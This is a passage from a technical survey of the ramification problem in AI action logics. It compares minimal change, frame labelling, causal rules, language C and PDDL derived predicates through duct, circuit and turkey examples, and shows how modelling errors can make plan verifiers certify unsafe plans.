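An equation that McCain and Turner, in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, prove equivalent to Winslett's definition makes the symmetry easy to see. Let B be the set of state constraints. Then S′ is a possible next state exactly when

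S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ∪ B ⊢ L}

Here L stands for a fluent or its negation, and ⊢ means "logically implies". So every fact in the next state must follow from the unchanged facts, the direct effect and the constraints. In the stuffy outcome, the unchanged fact is blocked1, which together with blocked2 implies stuffy. In the other outcome, the unchanged fact is ¬stuffy, which together with blocked2 implies ¬blocked1. Both derivations are valid, and the equation gives no basis for choosing between them.

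*Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions* (McCain 1997) uses a light and a switch to show that a constraint between variables does not specify how they are causally related. Suppose the light is on in every state in which the switch is closed. Closing the switch may cause the light to come on, but the constraint would also be true if the light going off made the switch open, if some third thing controlled both, or if there were no causal connection.

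Adding constraints sometimes leaves only one possible outcome. Ginsberg and Smith add that the ventilation displaces light objects and that the plant is light. This rules out a stuffy room with the plant on a duct, so the plant must leave the duct. But there seems to be no matching constraint for a heavy plant, because a state constraint describes a single moment, whereas "the plant stays where it was" compares two moments.

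### Exempting some fluents from inertia

Winslett suggested giving priority to keeping locations unchanged over keeping the air unchanged, which reduces her six outcomes to the one we would expect. Lifschitz (1990) made this idea systematic in *Frames in the space of situations*. The frame is the set of fluents to which inertia applies, and he traced the ramification problem to frames whose fluents are not independent of one another. *Stuffy* depends on the two ducts, so it should be left out of the frame.

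In Thielscher's formulation, which is typical of this family of methods, the program compares candidate states in two stages:

- A state is closer to the present one if it changes only some of the frame fluents that its rival changes, and no others.
- If both change the same frame fluents, the program compares the non-frame fluents in the same way.

If blocked1 and blocked2 are frame fluents and *stuffy* is a non-frame fluent, the stuffy outcome changes only one frame fluent, blocked2. The outcome in which the plant leaves also changes blocked1, so the program discards it. The cautious verifier still rejects the plan, but it can now prove that the plant is on duct 1 afterwards. A planner can no longer rely on the plant leaving.

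A modeller has to get the labels right, because they contain the causal knowledge that the constraint lacks. If *stuffy* were in the frame and blocked1 were not, the only possible next state would be the one in which the plant moves off the duct and the air stays fresh. Even a verifier that checked every outcome would then certify the plan, whereas two possible outcomes would at least warn the modeller that something is undecided.

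*Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* describes how Kartha and Lifschitz later sorted fluents into three classes: frame, frame-released and non-frame. The additional classes help in some cases, but the example of a small electric circuit shows a flaw in sorting fluents this way.

### Thielscher's circuit

The circuit has three switches, a light bulb and a relay, which is an electromagnet that can pull a switch open. Thielscher describes it with three constraints:

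light ↔ (sw1 ∧ sw2)

relay ↔ (¬sw1 ∧ sw3)

relay → ¬sw2

The bulb is on exactly when switch 1 is up and switch 2 is closed. The relay is active exactly when switch 1 is down and switch 3 is closed, and an active relay holds switch 2 open. At the start, switch 1 is down, switch 2 is closed, switch 3 is open, and the relay and the bulb are off.

When somebody flips switch 1, the bulb should respond, and switch 2 should not jump. This makes the switches frame fluents and the bulb a non-frame fluent. By the same reasoning the relay is a non-frame fluent. Now somebody closes switch 3. The constraints do not allow switch 1 to be down while switches 2 and 3 are both closed, so another switch has to move:

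| | Intended outcome | Unintended outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 | stays down | moves up by itself |
| Switch 2 | the relay opens it | stays closed |
| Relay | becomes active | stays off |
| Bulb | stays off | comes on |
| Frame fluents that change | sw3, sw2 | sw3, sw1 |

Each outcome changes a frame fluent that the other leaves unchanged, so the program keeps both. A verifier cannot prove that the bulb stays off, and an optimistic planner could use switch 3 to turn on the light. In an earlier version of the circuit, flipping switch 1 also has two possible outcomes. Either the relay moves switch 2, or switch 3 opens by itself.

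Switch 2 should stay as it is when the bulb could change instead, but it should change when the relay pulls on it. Taking switch 2 out of the frame fixes the case above but breaks the simplest one. If switch 1 is flipped up while switch 3 is open, either the bulb comes on or switch 2 opens. Each outcome changes one non-frame fluent, so the two are tied again.

Three ranks do work, with switch 1 at the top, switch 2 and the relay in the middle, and the bulb at the bottom. Thielscher considers this repair but objects that it puts two similar switches in different classes and that the modeller has to analyse the possible chains of effects to find the ranking. He expects larger domains to need more and more classes. The objection seems right to the extent that the method was supposed to derive those chains itself. His own solution states separately which fluents can directly influence which others,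 so it belongs with the causal rules that replaced this approach.

Another of Thielscher's circuits raises a more serious problem for safety proofs. In this one, the relay becomes active when switches 1 and 3 are both closed. A light detector trips if the bulb comes on, and it stays tripped afterwards. Switches 2 and 3 start closed, and somebody closes switch 1. This completes the bulb's circuit and also activates the relay, which opens switch 2. The bulb ends up off, but it may first flash and trip the detector. The two realistic outcomes differ only in whether the detector has tripped. The outcome with a tripped detector includes every change in the other plus one more, so minimal change discards it.

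If we rank switches 1 and 3 above switch 2 to stop switch 3 from opening by itself, the method leaves a single next state, in which the detector has not tripped. A verifier checking that the detector never trips would examine every next state it was given and certify the action, but minimal change has excluded the real next state. The proof is therefore wrong, whereas in the plant example minimal change allowed too many next states and caused some good plans to be rejected.

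### Effect or obstacle

Even when it is clear which fluent should change to satisfy a constraint, the correct outcome may be that the action fails. McCain's example is a turkey, with the constraint that whatever walks is alive. Killing a walking turkey has the indirect effect that it stops walking, but an attempt to make a dead turkey walk should fail. Minimal change handles the killing correctly. However, the only legal state in which the dead turkey walks is one in which it is alive, so the program predicts that coaxing it to walk revives it.

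Vo and Foo (2005) recount in *Reasoning about Action* that Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter separated two uses of constraints in 1994. Ramification constraints produce indirect effects, and qualification constraints add preconditions that the action's description does not mention. In an example of theirs that McCain and Turner simplify, an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow, and the second block is already yellow. If the decree is a ramification constraint, painting the first block yellow changes the colour of the second. If it is a qualification constraint, nobody can paint the first block yellow. Lin and Reiter intended the decree as a qualification constraint.

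But a painter who has paint can disobey an emperor's decree, so for a safety proof the decree probably belongs in the specification, like the requirement that "the room must never be stuffy".

Constraints that produce indirect effects and constraints that block actions are written the same way, as Vo and Foo note, so the modeller has to say which is which. The answer can also depend on the action. Ginsberg and Smith point out that a potato in the tailpipe keeps a car from starting but would not stop a space shuttle from taking off. They therefore attach to each action a list of the constraints that can block it. The program computes the next state ignoring those constraints, then checks whether the result violates any of them. If it does, the action fails.

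Three blocks, A, B and C, stand in a row, with a rigid bar joining A and B, and a robot pushes A into B's place. One constraint can block the move: two blocks cannot share a place. The bar pushes B into C's place, and nothing moves C, so B and C would share a place and the move fails. Without C, the move succeeds, because the bar pushes B out of A's way. The modeller did not have to list either case. This works well for collisions, though someone still has to list the constraints that can block each action.

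A mistake in that list can invalidate a safety proof. Suppose a modeller lists the stuffiness rule as one that can block the robot's actions. With the plant on duct 1, the model then implies that the robot cannot put the television on duct 2. Under Ginsberg and Smith's convention, an action with no possible outcome leaves the world as it was, so the room stays fresh in the model. A verifier that checks only whether the specification is true in every next state will also pass the plan, since there is no next state to check. A verifier that also requires a proof that each action can be carried out will reject it. In reality, the robot can put the television on duct 2, and doing so makes the room stuffy.

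## Deriving indirect effects from causal rules

A constraint doesn't specify which fluent must change to satisfy it. The repairs described so far supply that information indirectly, by ranking fluents or by listing which constraints can block an action. In 1995 Fangzhen Lin, McCain and Turner, and Thielscher each proposed stating it directly, as rules with a direction. According to Strass and Thielscher's *A general first-order solution to the ramification problem with cycles*, they reached the idea independently. All three versions solve the duct example, but they differ on momentary effects and effects that feed back on themselves. In at least one such case, one method certifies a plan that another rejects.

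### Every fact in the next state needs a cause

McCain and Turner write a causal rule as φ ⇒ ψ, meaning that φ brings about ψ. The room with two ducts needs three rules:

blocked1 ∧ blocked2 ⇒ stuffy

¬blocked1 ⇒ ¬stuffy

¬blocked2 ⇒ ¬stuffy

A program can apply a rule only from left to right. If both ducts are blocked, it can derive *stuffy*. But if the air is fresh and duct 2 is blocked, it cannot derive that duct 1 is clear, although the state constraint implies it.

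Let R be the set of rules, and write X ⊢ᴿ L if ordinary logic together with the rules in R leads from the facts in X to the fact L. After an action with direct effect E in state S, a state S′ is a possible next state exactly when

S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢ᴿ L}

This is the equation for minimal change with rules in place of constraints. S ∩ S′ is again the set of unchanged facts, and everything else in S′ must come from the direct effect and the rules. The equation is a fixpoint condition because S′ appears on both sides. To solve it, one guesses a state S′ and checks that the right-hand side equals it.

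With the plant on duct 1, S is {blocked1, ¬blocked2, ¬stuffy} and E is {blocked2}. Three candidates are worth checking:

| Candidate S′ | Unchanged facts plus direct effect | What the rules add | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocked1, blocked2, stuffy | blocked1, blocked2 | stuffy | matches S′, so it is a next state |
| ¬blocked1, blocked2, ¬stuffy | ¬stuffy, blocked2 | nothing | ¬blocked1 has no cause, so it is not |
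| blocked1, blocked2, ¬stuffy | blocked1, ¬stuffy, blocked2 | stuffy | contradiction, so it is not |

The condition rules out the second candidate, in which the plant leaves the duct without a cause, and the third, which the STRIPS rule produces. Only the state with the stuffy room remains, and reaching this result doesn't require ranking the fluents. The condition also gives the right result in Winslett's example of the bird cage and the newspaper. No rule causes the newspaper to move onto a duct, so moving the television to the floor has one outcome, in which the room is ventilated again.

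McCain and Turner prove that the next states under a set of rules are always among those that minimal change allows under the corresponding constraints. Rules therefore only ever remove outcomes, and a proof is safe only if the removed outcomes really cannot happen. Suppose a modeller gets the direction wrong and replaces the first rule with

blocked2 ∧ ¬stuffy ⇒ ¬blocked1

The only next state is now the one in which the plant moves away, so even a verifier that checks every outcome certifies the plan. The mistake is hard to catch by inspecting states because the correct and reversed rules correspond to the same constraint and so rule out the same state.

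Directed rules can still give unintended indirect effects if the method selects the nearest legal state. In 1993 Gerhard Brewka and Joachim Hertzberg combined causal rules with minimal change, and McCain and Turner test the combination on a household that has water but no wine. An action puts water or wine on the table, and a rule prevents wine from being on the table if the household has none. Under Brewka and Hertzberg's definition, the household may end up having wine after the action. Under McCain and Turner's fixpoint condition, the only outcome is water on the table, because nothing causes the household to have wine.

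The condition also distinguishes indirect effects from constraints that block an action. With the rule ¬alive ⇒ ¬walking, a killed turkey stops walking, but no rule can bring a dead turkey back to life, so coaxing it to walk has no next state. McCain and Turner take that to mean the action is impossible. A modeller who wants a constraint φ only to block actions can write ¬φ ⇒ False, which covers the emperor's decree about the yellow blocks. Writing True ⇒ φ instead reproduces minimal change exactly. The stuffiness constraint can therefore be written in three ways, which give different results when the robot tries to put down the television. Under the directed rules the room becomes stuffy, under True ⇒ φ either the room becomes stuffy or the plant moves, and under ¬φ ⇒ False the robot cannot put the television down.

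### Lin's suitcase

Lin expressed the same asymmetry in the situation calculus with a new predicate. Caused(p, v, s) means that something causes fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. Lin's example from 1995 is a suitcase with two latches and a spring that opens it when both latches are up:

up1(s) ∧ up2(s) → Caused(open, true, s)

Whatever something causes to be true is true, and likewise for false. A fluent without a cause for changing keeps its value:

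F(do(a, s)) ↔ Caused(F, true, do(a, s)) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬Caused(F, false, do(a, s)))

Suppose the suitcase is closed with latch 1 down and latch 2 up, and somebody flips latch 1 up. The constraint would allow latch 2 to snap down and keep the suitcase closed. But the axioms contain no cause for latch 2 to go down, so it stays up and the suitcase opens.

This argument assumes that Caused is true only where some axiom makes it true. Lin enforces this by circumscription, which minimises a predicate. The same method went wrong when Hanks and McDermott applied it to abnormalities, but it is harmless here because every axiom about Caused has the form W → Caused(p, v, s), where W does not mention Caused, as Lin (2011) points out in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (first published in 2003). Minimising Caused then amounts to replacing "if" with "if and only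 if", so a fluent has a cause exactly when one of the listed conditions is true. This is Reiter's completeness assumption applied to the rules as well as to the actions.

The suitcase has only one rule, so when a latch is pushed back down, the suitcase correctly stays open by inertia. A room also needs rules for recovery, because clearing a duct lets fresh air in. If a modeller wrote only the rule for becoming stuffy, the modelled room would never recover, and the verifier would reject some good plans. Omitting that rule and keeping the two for fresh air is the dangerous mistake, because the modelled room could never become stuffy and the verifier could accept plans that make the real room stuffy.

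### Chains of causal relationships

Both methods compare the state before the action with the state after it, whereas Thielscher computes the steps in between. A causal relationship has the form

ε causes ρ if Φ

where ε is the change that triggers the effect, ρ is the indirect effect and Φ is a condition that merely has to be true at the time. The program keeps two things, the current state and a list of the changes so far. It starts with the direct effects. A relationship may fire if ε is on the list, Φ is true and ρ is currently false. It then makes ρ true and adds it to the list. When the state satisfies all the constraints, the program may stop, and that state is a next state. If several relationships can fire, the program tries every order.

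In the television example, the chain has one link. The direct effect gives the state {blocked1, blocked2, ¬stuffy} and the list {blocked2}. The relationship "blocked2 causes stuffy if blocked1" then applies, and the room becomes stuffy.

The list is necessary because the current state does not always determine what should happen next. In Thielscher's example, a spring joins two switches so that they cannot both be closed. Closing either switch while the other is closed should open the other one. In either case, both switches are closed before the spring acts, and only the list shows which one has just moved.

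A modeller does not have to write the relationships one by one. Thielscher generates them from the constraints plus what he calls influence information, a list of pairs showing which fluents can directly affect which others. For the room the pairs are (blocked1, stuffy) and (blocked2, stuffy). The program looks at each way of violating the constraint and adds a relationship that corrects it, as long as the correction runs along one of the pairs. This gives four:

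- blocked1 causes stuffy if blocked2
- blocked2 causes stuffy if blocked1
- ¬blocked1 causes ¬stuffy
- ¬blocked2 causes ¬stuffy

Deriving indirect effects from causal relationships can make a model much shorter than writing them into the actions. If one switch belongs to n circuits, each with a second switch and a bulb of its own, a complete description of toggling it needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ separate cases when the effects are written into the action, but only 4n relationships when they are derived. For ten circuits that is 2,048 cases against 40 relationships. In the worst case the number of generated relationships also grows exponentially. However, Thielscher expects large models to consist mostly of constraints that each involve a few fluents, in which case the number grows in proportion to the size of the model.

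If the modeller lists the pair (blocked1, stuffy) but forgets (blocked2, stuffy), putting the television on duct 2 violates the constraint and no causal relationship can correct it, so the program finds no next state. Thielscher reads this as a hidden precondition, so the model implies that the robot cannot put the television there. A verifier that requires a proof that each action is possible will stop here and expose the gap, whereas a missing stuffiness constraint causes no such failure.

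Thielscher proves that his chains reach every next state that the fixpoint condition accepts, at least when each rule has a definite consequence with no "or" in it. The chains also reach some states that the condition misses, such as the flash in his circuit with the light detector. Switches 2 and 3 are closed and somebody closes switch 1. One possible chain is:

1. Switch 1 causes the bulb to come on, since switch 2 is closed.
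2. The bulb causes the detector to trip.
3. Switch 1 causes the relay to become active, since switch 3 is closed.
4. The relay causes switch 2 to open.
5. Switch 2 causes the bulb to go off.

If the relay acts before the bulb, the detector does not trip, so the program finds both outcomes and a verifier will reject the action. The fixpoint condition accepts only the outcome in which the detector does not trip. In the other outcome, the unchanged facts are that switch 3 is closed and the bulb is off, and no rule leads from these facts and the closing of switch 1 to a tripped detector. McCain and Turner present their condition's guarantee of minimal change as a virtue, but here it allows a false safety certificate.

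Separating the trigger from the condition also allows distinctions that a rule cannot express. A turkey standing on a trapdoor dies if somebody opens it. Thielscher supposes that the turkey is alert enough never to walk onto an open trapdoor, so he lets the trapdoor affect whether the turkey is alive but not where it is. The turkey's death is then an indirect effect of opening the door, and luring the turkey onto an open door is impossible. The rule "on the trapdoor and trapdoor open ⇒ not alive" treats the two cases alike. The extra precision has a drawback for safety proofs, because the model turns an assumption about the turkey's behaviour into a fact about which actions are possible.

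### Steady and stabilising constraints

Trying every order produces a different kind of error. Thielscher's 1998 paper *Reasoning About Actions* describes a table with a full bowl of soup on it. If somebody lifts one side, the soup spills and stains the cloth, but if two people lift both sides together, the soup does not spill. The model's two constraints are that each side of the table is either on the ground or in the air, and that there is a stain if exactly one side is in the air.

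The direct effects of lifting both sides of the table are that the left side and the right side are no longer on the ground. The program derives the indirect effects one at a time. Suppose it first derives that the left side is in the air. The model still lists the right side as not in the air, so the relationship "left side in the air causes stain if right side not in the air" can fire. If it does, the stain remains in the model after the program derives that the right side is also in the air. This stain results from the order of the computation and does not occur on the actual table.

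Thielscher argues that the problem arises because the two constraints are of different kinds. A steady constraint, such as the link between "not on the ground" and "in the air", cannot fail even for an instant. A stabilising constraint can fail briefly after an action and then becomes true again. The spill constraint is stabilising, and so is the one in his stuffy-room example, where the air is still fresh for a short time after the last clear duct becomes blocked. The revised procedure first fires relationships from steady constraints until all of those constraints are true. It may then fire one relationship from a stabilising constraint, after which it settles the steady ones again, and so on. With these labels, lifting both sides has one outcome, in which the cloth stays clean.

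Without the labels, the error is on the cautious side, since a spurious stain can only lead a verifier to reject a good plan. Wrong labels are worse because they can lead it to certify an unsafe one. In the circuit with the detector, all the constraints are stabilising. If a modeller marks the two about the relay as steady, perhaps because relays are fast, the program has to open switch 2 before the bulb can come on. The flash disappears from the model, and the verifier certifies the action. Using these labels therefore means assuming that one physical process always finishes before another, and somebody has to check that assumption against the hardware.

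An explicit clock would make the timing of indirect effects precise, but Thielscher decided against one because the exact delays are often unknown and because a model with delays must also account for whatever else happens during them. His 1997 paper suggests, as an informal guide, that one step of a model should cover everything that happens until somebody has a chance to act again. By that test the duct model is too coarse. A robot that rests the television on duct 2 for a few seconds while crossing the room can remove it before the air goes stale, but in the model the room is stuffy as soon as the duct is blocked.

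### Effects that cause each other

Two interlocked gear wheels turn together or not at all. This example, which Strass and Thielscher take from work by Marc Denecker and colleagues, needs four rules: wheel 1 turning causes wheel 2 to turn, wheel 1 stopping causes wheel 2 to stop, and the same two rules with the wheels swapped. Suppose both wheels are still and the robot only waits. In a logic that requires only that each change have a cause, both wheels can start turning, each causing the other to turn.

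The fixpoint condition excludes this outcome. If both wheels have started, no fact is unchanged, and waiting has no direct effect, so the rules derive nothing. Thielscher's chains exclude it too, because the list of changes starts empty and no causal relationship can apply. In both methods, effects must be derived step by step from something the action did.

Ordinary first-order logic cannot in general express "reachable from here in some number of steps", so methods that translate rules into axioms have difficulty with cycles. Thielscher's own axioms for his chains use second-order logic. Strass and Thielscher report that cycles are not handled by Lin's 1995 theory or by Murray Shanahan's treatment of indirect effects in the event calculus, a logic in which events start and end fluents along a single timeline. They add that Lin and Soutchanski later extended Lin's theory to handle cycles.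 Denecker and colleagues instead changed the logic, treating the effects of an action as an inductive definition, like the one that defines "ancestor" from "parent", where a conclusion counts only if it can be constructed in steps from the base cases. Denecker and Eugenia Ternovska later built such definitions into the situation calculus, which made the semantics more complicated.

Strass and Thielscher found a way to stay within first-order logic for a restricted class of rules. Their program searches the rules for loops, which are sets of facts that can all cause one another. The gear wheels have two, {wheel 1 turns, wheel 2 turns} and {wheel 1 is still, wheel 2 is still}. A loop is active during an action if the action or a rule from outside the loop directly produces one of its facts. The axioms require a fluent to be true exactly when it has a cause for being true, and false exactly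 when it has a cause for being false. Strass and Thielscher also give a fluent a cause for keeping its old value when a loop could change it but is not active. While the robot waits, neither loop is active, so wheel 1 has a cause for standing still, and an outcome in which it turns contradicts the axioms. If somebody turns wheel 1, the action directly produces a fact in the first loop, so that loop is active and both wheels turn.

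They prove that these axioms agree exactly with a step-by-step definition of the next state, though the number of loops can grow exponentially with the number of fluents. Their rules check conditions only in the states before and after the action. This handles the soup bowl without any labels, because a spill depends on where the other side of the table ends up. But it misses effects that come and go in between, and they concede that their method does not directly reproduce an example in which switching on a faulty circuit sends a current that blows a fuse, and the blown fuse stops the current.

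For a safety proof, missing the momentary current is more serious than wrongly allowing the wheels to turn, because it leaves out an outcome that can occur.

### Compiling rules into successor state axioms

If a program can turn causal rules into successor state axioms before planning begins, the planner and the verifier do not need to know anything about causes. Sheila McIlraith did this in 2000 for constraints whose fluents fall into layers, with each fluent depending only on layers below it, which excludes cycles. Lin's procedure produces one axiom for each fluent and each action. Write F for the fluent before the action and F′ for the fluent afterwards. The template is Reiter's, with the rules added:

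F′ ↔ (a direct effect or a rule makes F true) ∨ (F ∧ no direct effect or rule makes F false)

Conditions of direct effects refer to the state before the action, and conditions of rules refer to the state after it. No action affects *stuffy* directly, so only the three rules matter:

stuffy′ ↔ (blocked1′ ∧ blocked2′) ∨ (stuffy ∧ ¬(¬blocked1′ ∨ ¬blocked2′))

The second half is true only if both ducts are blocked afterwards, which the first half already covers. What remains is stuffy′ ↔ blocked1′ ∧ blocked2′, the original constraint applied to the new state. The two ducts have successor state axioms of their own, and substituting those gives

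stuffy(do(a, s)) ↔ [a = put1 ∨ (blocked1(s) ∧ a ≠ take1)] ∧ [a = put2 ∨ (blocked2(s) ∧ a ≠ take2)]

Under this formula, the room is stuffy after an action exactly when each duct either has just received an object or already had one that the action did not remove. For put2 the formula reduces to blocked1(s), which a modeller would otherwise have to add to the action by hand. The formula works in regression like any other axiom.

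Lin implemented the procedure in Prolog. The program also writes out each action in the style of STRIPS, with add and delete lists and any effects that depend on the state. Lin ran it on many of the standard test problems for planners, including one in which a monkey walks around, pushes a box and collects a banana, a knife and a glass. One rule in Lin's version is that if the monkey has the knife, the knife is wherever the monkey is. From such rules the program derived that walking to another place moves everything the monkey is carrying.

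The published hand-written version of the walking action left out this indirect effect. As Lin notes, a planner using it could not achieve the goal of moving the banana elsewhere. A verifier using it could prove that the knife never leaves its original place, even as the monkey carries it away. Planning researchers had already used and shared this small model, so the omission is some evidence that careful people forget indirect effects when they write actions by hand.

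The program took 8 seconds for the monkey's 27 actions and 26 fluents on a 1 GHz computer, and spent about 90 per cent of that time on effects that depend on the state. The problem is coNP-hard, so no method is expected to be fast on every input. Every type of object must have a fixed, finite list of members, although Lin proves that for some simple classes of models the results carry over to other lists. The modeller still has to supply all the preconditions. Lin also proves the translation sound, so whatever follows from the compiled axioms for an action follows from the original causal theory. Where cyclic rules don't settle a value, the program leaves it open. For example, from the rule that p causes p, it derives that p stays true if it was true, but leaves p open if it was false.

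Before this theory was developed, David Wilkins's planner SIPE (1988) already deduced effects from similar rules with triggers and conditions, but Wilkins specified no logic for reasoning with them. The standard planning language later adopted a more limited device, the derived predicate, whose value a planner recomputes in each state.

### Language C and the Causal Calculator

McCain and Turner revised their theory in 1997 so that it no longer needs separate inference steps. In their nonmonotonic causal theories a law F ⇒ G means that if F is true, G has a cause. A complete description of the world is acceptable if the facts true in it are exactly the facts that have causes in it. Enrico Giunchiglia and Vladimir Lifschitz built the action language C on the same idea, and Giunchiglia, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents*, an older paper that they posted online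 in 2023, extend it to fluents with more than two values, such as the location of a box. The room looks like this in C:

caused stuffy if blocked1 ∧ blocked2

caused ¬stuffy if ¬blocked1 ∨ ¬blocked2

put2 causes blocked2

inertial blocked1, ¬blocked1, blocked2, ¬blocked2

The modeller declares inertia for each fluent, so it is no longer a principle of the logic. "Inertial F" abbreviates "caused F if F after F", which means that if F was true before and is true now, its staying true has a cause. In the version above, *stuffy* has no inertia and always follows the ducts. If the modeller forgets the first law, nothing causes the air to be either fresh or stuffy when both ducts are blocked. There is then no transition to such a state, and putting the television on duct 2 appears impossible. If *stuffy* were inertial, the same omission would let the room stay fresh even with both ducts blocked.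 Withholding inertia from a fluent is an easy way to expose a missing rule, provided the verifier checks that actions are possible.

C can also describe actions that happen at the same time. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe boxes that can move between places, with a law that two boxes never share a place, so a box can move into an occupied place only if the box there moves out in the same step. For an action with an uncertain result, such as tossing a coin, the modeller writes "caused heads if heads after toss" and the same for tails, so whichever result occurs has a cause.

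Under laws of this kind, a fact can count as its own explanation, so cycles are a problem again. Giunchiglia and colleagues show that the single law "if c = 1 then c = 1 has a cause" is enough to explain c = 1. In the same way, the four gear-wheel rules written in C allow both wheels to start turning while the robot waits, which the fixpoint condition of 1995 excluded.

A program can translate the laws of a large class of these theories into propositional formulas. The Causal Calculator, an automated system for planning and reasoning about actions, grew out of this work.

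| Method | Cycles | Order of propagation | Nondeterminism | Tool support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixpoint condition (McCain and Turner) | handles them | none; compares first and last state | several next states | none of its own |
| Causal relationships (Thielscher) | handles them | tries every order; steady constraints first since 1998 | several next states, including those after a brief effect | axioms in the fluent calculus |
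| Compiled rules (Lin) | leaves the outcome open | none; all rules apply to the next state | meant for deterministic actions; flags uncertain effects | Prolog program that writes STRIPS-style actions |
| Language C (Giunchiglia and Lifschitz) | allows self-supporting effects | none; all laws apply to the next state | several next states | Causal Calculator |
| Loop formulas (Strass and Thielscher) | handles them for a restricted class of rules | conditions refer to first or last state | several next states | automatic translation to first-order logic |

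## Writing indirect effects for planners and plan checkers

Most planners read files in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) and do not accept causal rules. Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced PDDL in 1998, and it is now the dominant language for classical planning problems. In PDDL, the modeller can either add an indirect effect to every action that may trigger it, as a conditional effect, or state it once, as a derived predicate.

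### The duct room in PDDL

With conditional effects, the room needs these four actions (leaving out the declarations):

```
(:action put1  :precondition (not (blocked1))
               :effect (and (blocked1) (when (blocked2) (stuffy))))
(:action put2  :precondition (not (blocked2))
               :effect (and (blocked2) (when (blocked1) (stuffy))))
(:action take1 :precondition (blocked1)
               :effect (and (not (blocked1)) (not (stuffy))))
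(:action take2 :precondition (blocked2)
               :effect (and (not (blocked2)) (not (stuffy))))
```

A `when` clause takes effect only if its condition is true before the action, so putting an object on duct 2 makes the room stuffy if duct 1 was already blocked. Lin's compiler can generate such clauses from rules, but a modeller who writes them by hand can easily get one wrong. Suppose the robot can also push a sofa over both ducts at once. If the modeller copies the clauses from `put1` and `put2` into the new action, the room stays fresh in the model when neither duct was blocked beforehand. The sofa action needs `(stuffy)` as an unconditional effect.

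With a derived predicate, the actions list only their direct effects:

```
(:derived (stuffy) (and (blocked1) (blocked2)))

(:action put2  :precondition (not (blocked2))
               :effect (blocked2))
```

The other three actions get shorter in the same way, and the sofa needs no special treatment. If there turns out to be a third duct, the modeller adds one condition to the `:derived` line. In the version with conditional effects, the modeller has to rewrite `put1` and `put2` as well as write the actions for the new duct.

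Both versions still lack the safety specification. A PDDL goal describes only the last state of a plan, so a plan that makes the room stuffy and airs it afterwards would satisfy the goal `(not (stuffy))`. One remedy is to add `(not (stuffy))` to the precondition of every action as well as to the goal. Every state in a plan either comes before an action or is the last one, so the room is then never stuffy during a valid plan.

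PDDL treats a fact as false unless it has been stated or derived. If the modeller forgets the `:derived` line, *stuffy* is false in every state and a plan that blocks both ducts is valid. If the predicate were instead *fresh*, with a rule that a clear duct makes the room fresh, forgetting the rule would make *fresh* false in every state, and no plan would pass. It therefore seems sensible to choose predicates for which "true" means "safe". This does not help if the modeller writes the rule but overlooks something else that spoils the air, such as a burning candle.

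### What a derived predicate can express

The first version of PDDL had derived predicates, called axioms. Version 2.1 dropped them because the organisers of the 2002 planning competition found it unclear when the rules determined a unique value. They returned in 2004, largely because of results that Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel (2005) present in full in *In Defense of PDDL Axioms*. The paper also defines what the rules mean.

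Predicates are either basic or derived. Actions can change basic predicates. Derived predicates may appear in preconditions, `when` conditions and goals, but not in an action's effects or in the initial state. To find the derived facts in a state, the planner starts with none and applies the rules that define them until nothing new follows. Like causal rules, these rules work only from condition to conclusion.

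A rule may refer to its own predicate. Suppose that a room gets air from a clear duct of its own or through an open door from another room that gets air:

```
(:derived (aired ?r)
   (or (has-clear-duct ?r)
       (exists (?q) (and (door-open ?r ?q) (aired ?q)))))
```

If two rooms have an open door between them and no clear duct, each would get air if the other did. The planner starts with both rooms without air, and no rule applies, so they stay that way. Derived predicates thus avoid the problem of the gear wheels that set each other turning. Thiébaux and colleagues' own example is a power network, in which the open and closed switches determine which lines a source feeds. They know of no intuitive way to compute which lines are fed inside an action.

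If one rule derived *p* from the absence of *q* and another derived *q* from the absence of *p*, the result would depend on which rule the planner applied first. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore require that the modeller can sort the predicates into layers, so that each rule negates only basic predicates and derived predicates from lower layers. A program can check this in polynomial time. PDDL 2.2 is stricter and forbids rules from negating any derived predicate.

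Derived predicates suit definitions, but they have no inertia, so they cannot represent an effect that outlasts its cause. In Thielscher's circuit, the light detector stays tripped after the bulb goes off, but a derived *tripped* would become false again. A derived rule also cannot make the relay open switch 2, because people can flip that switch too, and a predicate cannot be both basic and derived. Both cases need conditional effects. If painting a wall also makes the room stuffy, a simple workaround is to have the painting action set a basic predicate *fumes* and to derive *stuffy* from either the fumes or the blocked ducts.

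A derived fact also changes at once, whereas air takes time to go stale. Fox and Long (2006), in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, added processes and events to the language and called the result PDDL+. A process changes a number continuously while its condition is true, and an event happens as soon as its condition becomes true:

```
(:process going-stale :precondition (and (blocked1) (blocked2))
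                      :effect (increase (staleness) (* #t 1)))
(:event   turns-stuffy :precondition (and (not (stuffy)) (>= (staleness) 10))
                       :effect (stuffy))
```

If `#t` counts minutes, the room becomes stuffy after ten minutes with both ducts blocked, and resting a television on duct 2 for a few seconds doesn't make it stuffy. *Stuffy* is now a basic predicate with inertia, so the model also needs a process and an event for recovery. Fox and Long define the meaning of such a model by translating it into a hybrid automaton, a mathematical machine that combines sudden jumps with continuous change.

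A PDDL+ plan contains only the agent's own actions. To validate it, a checker must work out which events and processes those actions trigger. *Expressive Power of PDDL+* compares this to constructing a proof, which a plan in the older PDDL 2.1 would have to supply explicitly. *Validating plans with exogenous events* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes how to account for such events.

### The cost of compiling derived predicates away

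Some researchers argued that planners don't need to support derived predicates, because a program can translate them into ordinary PDDL first. Thiébaux and colleagues asked how large the result would be. Their compilation scheme is a translation with these properties:

- The translated problem has a plan if and only if the original has one.
- The translated domain, meaning the predicates and actions, is at most polynomially larger than the original.
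- The initial state and goal only gain additions, which do not depend on the particular initial state or goal.
- The translator may take any amount of time.

A scheme preserves plan size polynomially if, for every plan of the original problem, the translation has a plan whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of that plan and of the problem. Their main theorem is that no such scheme exists unless EXPTIME = PSPACE, even for rules without negation. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and PSPACE is the class solvable with polynomial memory. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

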